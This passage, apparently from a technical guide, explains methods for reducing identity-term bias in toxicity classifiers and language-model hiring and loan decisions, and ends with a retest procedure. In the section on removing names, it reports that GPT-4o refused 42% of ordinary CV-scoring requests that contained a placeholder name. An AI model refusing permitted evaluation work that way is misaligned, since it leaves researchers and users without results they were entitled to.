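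The drawback of pairing was that the classifier missed more abuse. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the version with $\lambda = 5$ missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, swapping the term could change the correct label. A classifier that ignores identity terms can't recognise abuse like "That's so gay". Swapping terms can also give harmless text a very different meaning, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

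Garg and colleagues tried to protect such cases by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but this didn't work. The average score change from swapping terms in toxic comments still fell from 0.241 in the original classifier to 0.029. The penalty had made the classifier's internal representations of the terms nearly identical, which affected every comment that contained them.

A weaker penalty gave a better balance. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the effect of swapping terms in harmless comments only halved, to 0.071, but errors became more even across terms. The average difference between terms in the false positive rate fell from 0.084 to 0.058, and the difference in the share of toxic comments caught fell slightly, from 0.082 to 0.078. With $\lambda = 5$, the difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose to 0.112. The version with the smallest gap in mean scores therefore did not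 have the most even error rates.

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2022), in *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments*, object to making classifiers ignore identity terms, because the terms are often useful evidence. When a comment contains an identity term, their classifier instead uses an estimate of how subjective the comment is. They reason that abuse of a group expresses opinion more than fact. One version estimates subjectivity by comparing the comment with Wikipedia's summary of the term. The method outperformed an ordinary BERT classifier on all four datasets, mainly because it produced fewer false positives. It might still miss insults that are phrased calmly and sound factual.

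### Adjusting the finished scores

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can still change the scores it returns. The simplest adjustment is to subtract the measured gap from every score in the higher-scoring group. This equalises the means but can leave the classifier's errors unchanged.

Suppose a site removes comments that score above 0.5, and its classifier gives these scores to ten harmless and ten toxic comments about each of two groups:

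| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | eight at 0.10, two at 0.90 | three at 0.55, seven at 0.95 |
| Group B | ten at 0.16 | three at 0.55, seven at 0.95 |

The harmless comments average 0.26 for group A and 0.16 for group B, a gap of 0.10. If the operator subtracts 0.10 from every score in group A, the gap is zero. But the two harmless comments that scored 0.90 now score 0.80, so the site still removes them. The false positive rate remains 20% for group A and 0% for group B. The three toxic comments at 0.55 fall to 0.45, and the site now misses them.

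The operator could instead match the two distributions by giving the lowest-scoring comment about group A the score of the lowest-scoring comment about group B, and so on up the ranking. The two harmless comments at 0.90 rank above three of the toxic ones, so they get a score of 0.55 and the site still removes them. Two of the toxic comments get a score of 0.16. With a separate threshold of 0.92 for group A, the site keeps both harmless comments but also keeps three toxic ones.

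| Adjustment for group A | Harmless comments removed | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Subtract 0.10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Match the distributions | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Use a threshold of 0.92 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The site makes no errors on group B in any of these cases. Every adjustment fails for group A because two harmless comments score higher than three toxic ones, and none of the adjustments can reverse that order. Subtraction would work perfectly if the bias raised all of group A's scores by 0.10, as it might when a single word has the same effect in every sentence.

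Real classifiers can behave more like the example. Surana searched for a separate threshold for each group that would bring its error rate closest to that of comments mentioning no group. On new comments, the difference in error rate for white people fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and the difference for Muslims rose from 9.3 to 11.2. Surana's explanation is that most harmless comments already scored near zero while a few scored very high, so no threshold could separate those few from toxic comments. The small number of comments about each group may also have made the chosen thresholds unreliable.

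Sending uncertain cases to people has a similar weakness. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments that the original classifier was least certain about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the error rate was still 11 points higher for comments about white people than for comments that mention no group, because the classifier made many of its errors on comments about white people with high confidence.

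Adjusting scores also requires the operator to know which group a text belongs to, which is difficult when a comment names several groups or none. In hiring, adjusting scores by group may be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

A fixed adjustment can also become a new bias when the provider updates the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected candidates with distinctively white names for interview 2.12 percentage points more often than identical candidates with distinctively Black names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured the Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. Applying a 2.12-point correction for GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have given candidates with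 Black names an advantage of about 2.7 points.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

People who use a commercial language model as a classifier usually can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of this at Anthropic on the company's own Claude 2.0. They had a language model write templates for 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole, with "yes" always the better outcome for that person. They filled in each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which gave 9,450 questions.

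Their discrimination score is a mean score gap on the logit scale. For each question, they took the logit of the probability of "yes" for one group and subtracted the logit for a 60-year-old white man. They estimated the score with a mixed-effects model, but simple averages gave very similar results. The logit scale helps when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A rise from 0.95 to 0.98 is only 0.03 in probability, but it more than halves the chance of a refusal, and the logit rises by 0.95.

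Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effect was smaller when names signalled race than when the question stated it. The researchers then added various sentences to the prompt. Two of the most effective were a statement that discrimination was illegal and an instruction to decide as if the model had received a version of the question without the person's protected characteristics. With either sentence, the average discrimination score was about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into about 54%.

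To see whether the instructions distorted the decisions, the researchers compared the new decisions with the original ones and found a correlation of about 92%. This is only partly reassuring, because a correlation stays the same if the model becomes equally strict with everyone, and the questions had no correct answers to check against. The questions were also only about a paragraph long.

Bias increased when prompts were longer and more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which applicants to interview, and included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between races and between genders were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location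 and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap in the study favoured Black over white candidates, or women over men.

The gaps were hard to predict. In the three commercial models, they disappeared when the model had to explain its reasoning before it answered, then returned when the prompt specified only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the explanations did not help find the bias. In one test, changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

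In a 2026 follow-up, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues had five language models score 60 Japanese-language CVs from 1 to 10 under 12 pairs of names. CVs with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from an increase of 0.021 to a reduction of 0.068. The instruction may have had no effect, and it probably removed less than half of the gap. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

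Instructions may work better when they address a specific error. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that learns written exceptions to a moderation policy, each with conditions that limit when it applies. The paper reports fewer false positives for the affected groups without retraining. Without such conditions, an exception can also change scores for text it wasn't meant to cover. When Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma a general exception for reclaimed slurs, its scores for derogatory uses fell as well.

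### Removing the name or editing the model

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a program to replace each name with a placeholder. This removed nearly all of the gap, but it also made the two CVs in each pair identical, since they had differed only in the name. The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but not that removing names would be enough for real CVs, which contain other clues. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave the model out of the comparison.

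Karvonen and Marks tested one of those other clues. They removed the names and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Language models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymised CVs with subtle cultural markers. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite it as evidence that details such as hobbies and languages can still introduce bias.

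Karvonen and Marks's solution was to edit the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates internally as it reads a text. Language models often represent a concept such as gender as a direction in these numbers, so that texts about women lie further along it than texts about men. The edit moves every text to the midpoint:

1. Run the model on texts that signal each of the two groups, and average the activations for each group.
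2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction $u$ of length 1.
3. Calculate how far along $u$ each group's average lies, and call the midpoint $b$.
4. Whenever the model reads a new text, replace each activation $v$ with

$$
v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u ,
$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$. If the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3, every activation moves to 2 along that direction and stays the same in all others. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

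They found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short invented scenarios, then tested the edit on real CVs with realistic prompts. In four open models, the gaps always fell below 2.5 percentage points and usually below 1 point. The edit also reduced the bias from college names, although the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. This is better evidence of generalisation than Garg and colleagues' results with held-back terms, though the studies differ too much to compare directly.

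The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. An earlier version, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so customers can't apply it to GPT-4o or Claude. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

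*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) studied language models that make recommendations. Removing a gender direction reduced the difference between the models' internal representations of women and men, but the paper concludes that this may move the effect on outputs elsewhere without eliminating it. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

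Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, argue that even a model with equal outputs may not be safe to use. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name and found no racial gap in its decisions. But when they took the average difference between its activations for Black and white names, multiplied it by 5 to 40 and added it back at certain layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted. Changing a name would cause a far smaller shift, so this does not show bias in ordinary use. Their other tests are more relevant to an operator, because they introduced bias by rewording the prompt and by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of parameters. A model that passes today could therefore fail after a small update.

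### Corrections that need no list

Dixon and colleagues hoped that later methods would not depend on people choosing the terms. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, proposed one. When a model like BERT processes a word, it gives each word in the sentence an attention weight, which sets how much that word contributes to the result. If nearly all the weight for "girl" goes to "girl" itself, the model is largely ignoring the context. The spread of the weights $a_{ij}$ for word $i$ is its entropy,

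$$
H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij},
$$

which is highest when all the weights are equal. The method averages this over the words in each layer and rewards the model for higher values during training. It treats all words alike, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones might cause bias.

The researchers compared it with a method that reduces the influence of listed identity terms. The table shows results for detecting misogyny in English. The AUCs come from templates, and the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, comes from ordinary texts.

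| Classifier | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | F1 on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without correction | 0.710 | 0.666 | 0.696 |
| List-based method, full list | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.574 |
| List-based method, some terms missing | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.511 |
| Attention method, no list | 0.801 | 0.752 | 0.709 |

The list-based method reduced the bias when its list was complete, but it lost much of its accuracy on ordinary texts. When the list was incomplete, its subgroup AUC was worse than with no correction. The attention method avoided both problems here and also did better on a second English dataset. On Italian templates, however, every version of BERT had an AUC slightly below 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

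A list is still useful when the developer knows which word is causing the bias and has good harmless examples of it. The attention method is better when the affected groups are unknown, though the evidence for it comes from small BERT classifiers. Even then, the retest needs a list, because Attanasio and colleagues measured the remaining bias with templates and identity terms. Words with unusually low entropy under their method are good candidates to add to that list.

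### A procedure for the retest

A single comparison before and after the correction can mislead, because the gap varies between training runs. Suppose five runs of the original classifier have gaps of 0.05, 0.03, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.05, and five runs of the corrected one have gaps of 0.02, 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02. The average falls from 0.046 to 0.024. A developer who trained each version only once could have seen anything from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.01.

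1. Before making the correction, set aside some terms and some templates that nobody will use to develop it. Hold back whole groups as well as synonyms, and include names or dialect if the correction used identity terms.
2. Fix the measure, the operator's threshold and the equivalence margin in advance.
3. Choose the strength of the correction using only the remaining terms and templates. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), for example, tries a range of strengths and measures both bias and accuracy at each. The strength that looks best on one test set will usually look a little worse on another.
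4. If the correction involves training, train the original and corrected versions at least five times each, with different random seeds. Where the correction adds data, also train a control with the same amount of unrelated data.
5. Test familiar terms in new templates, new terms in familiar templates, and new terms in new templates. If the gap closes only for familiar terms, the correction depends on the list. If it closes only in familiar templates, it depends on their wording.
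6. Include toxic texts of many kinds. The 32 hateful sentences about women that Hy4 Preview missed in the test by Wang and Song came from 13 categories, including plain statements of dislike and altered spellings.
7. Check groups that the correction did not target.
8. Measure accuracy on ordinary texts, with both error rates for each group at the operator's threshold. For a language model, use the full prompt from the real application and count refusals.
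9. Report the change in the gap with a confidence interval that covers both templates and training runs, and show every run. Then check whether the remaining gap is within the margin.
10. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the threshold changes, using some templates that nobody has published.
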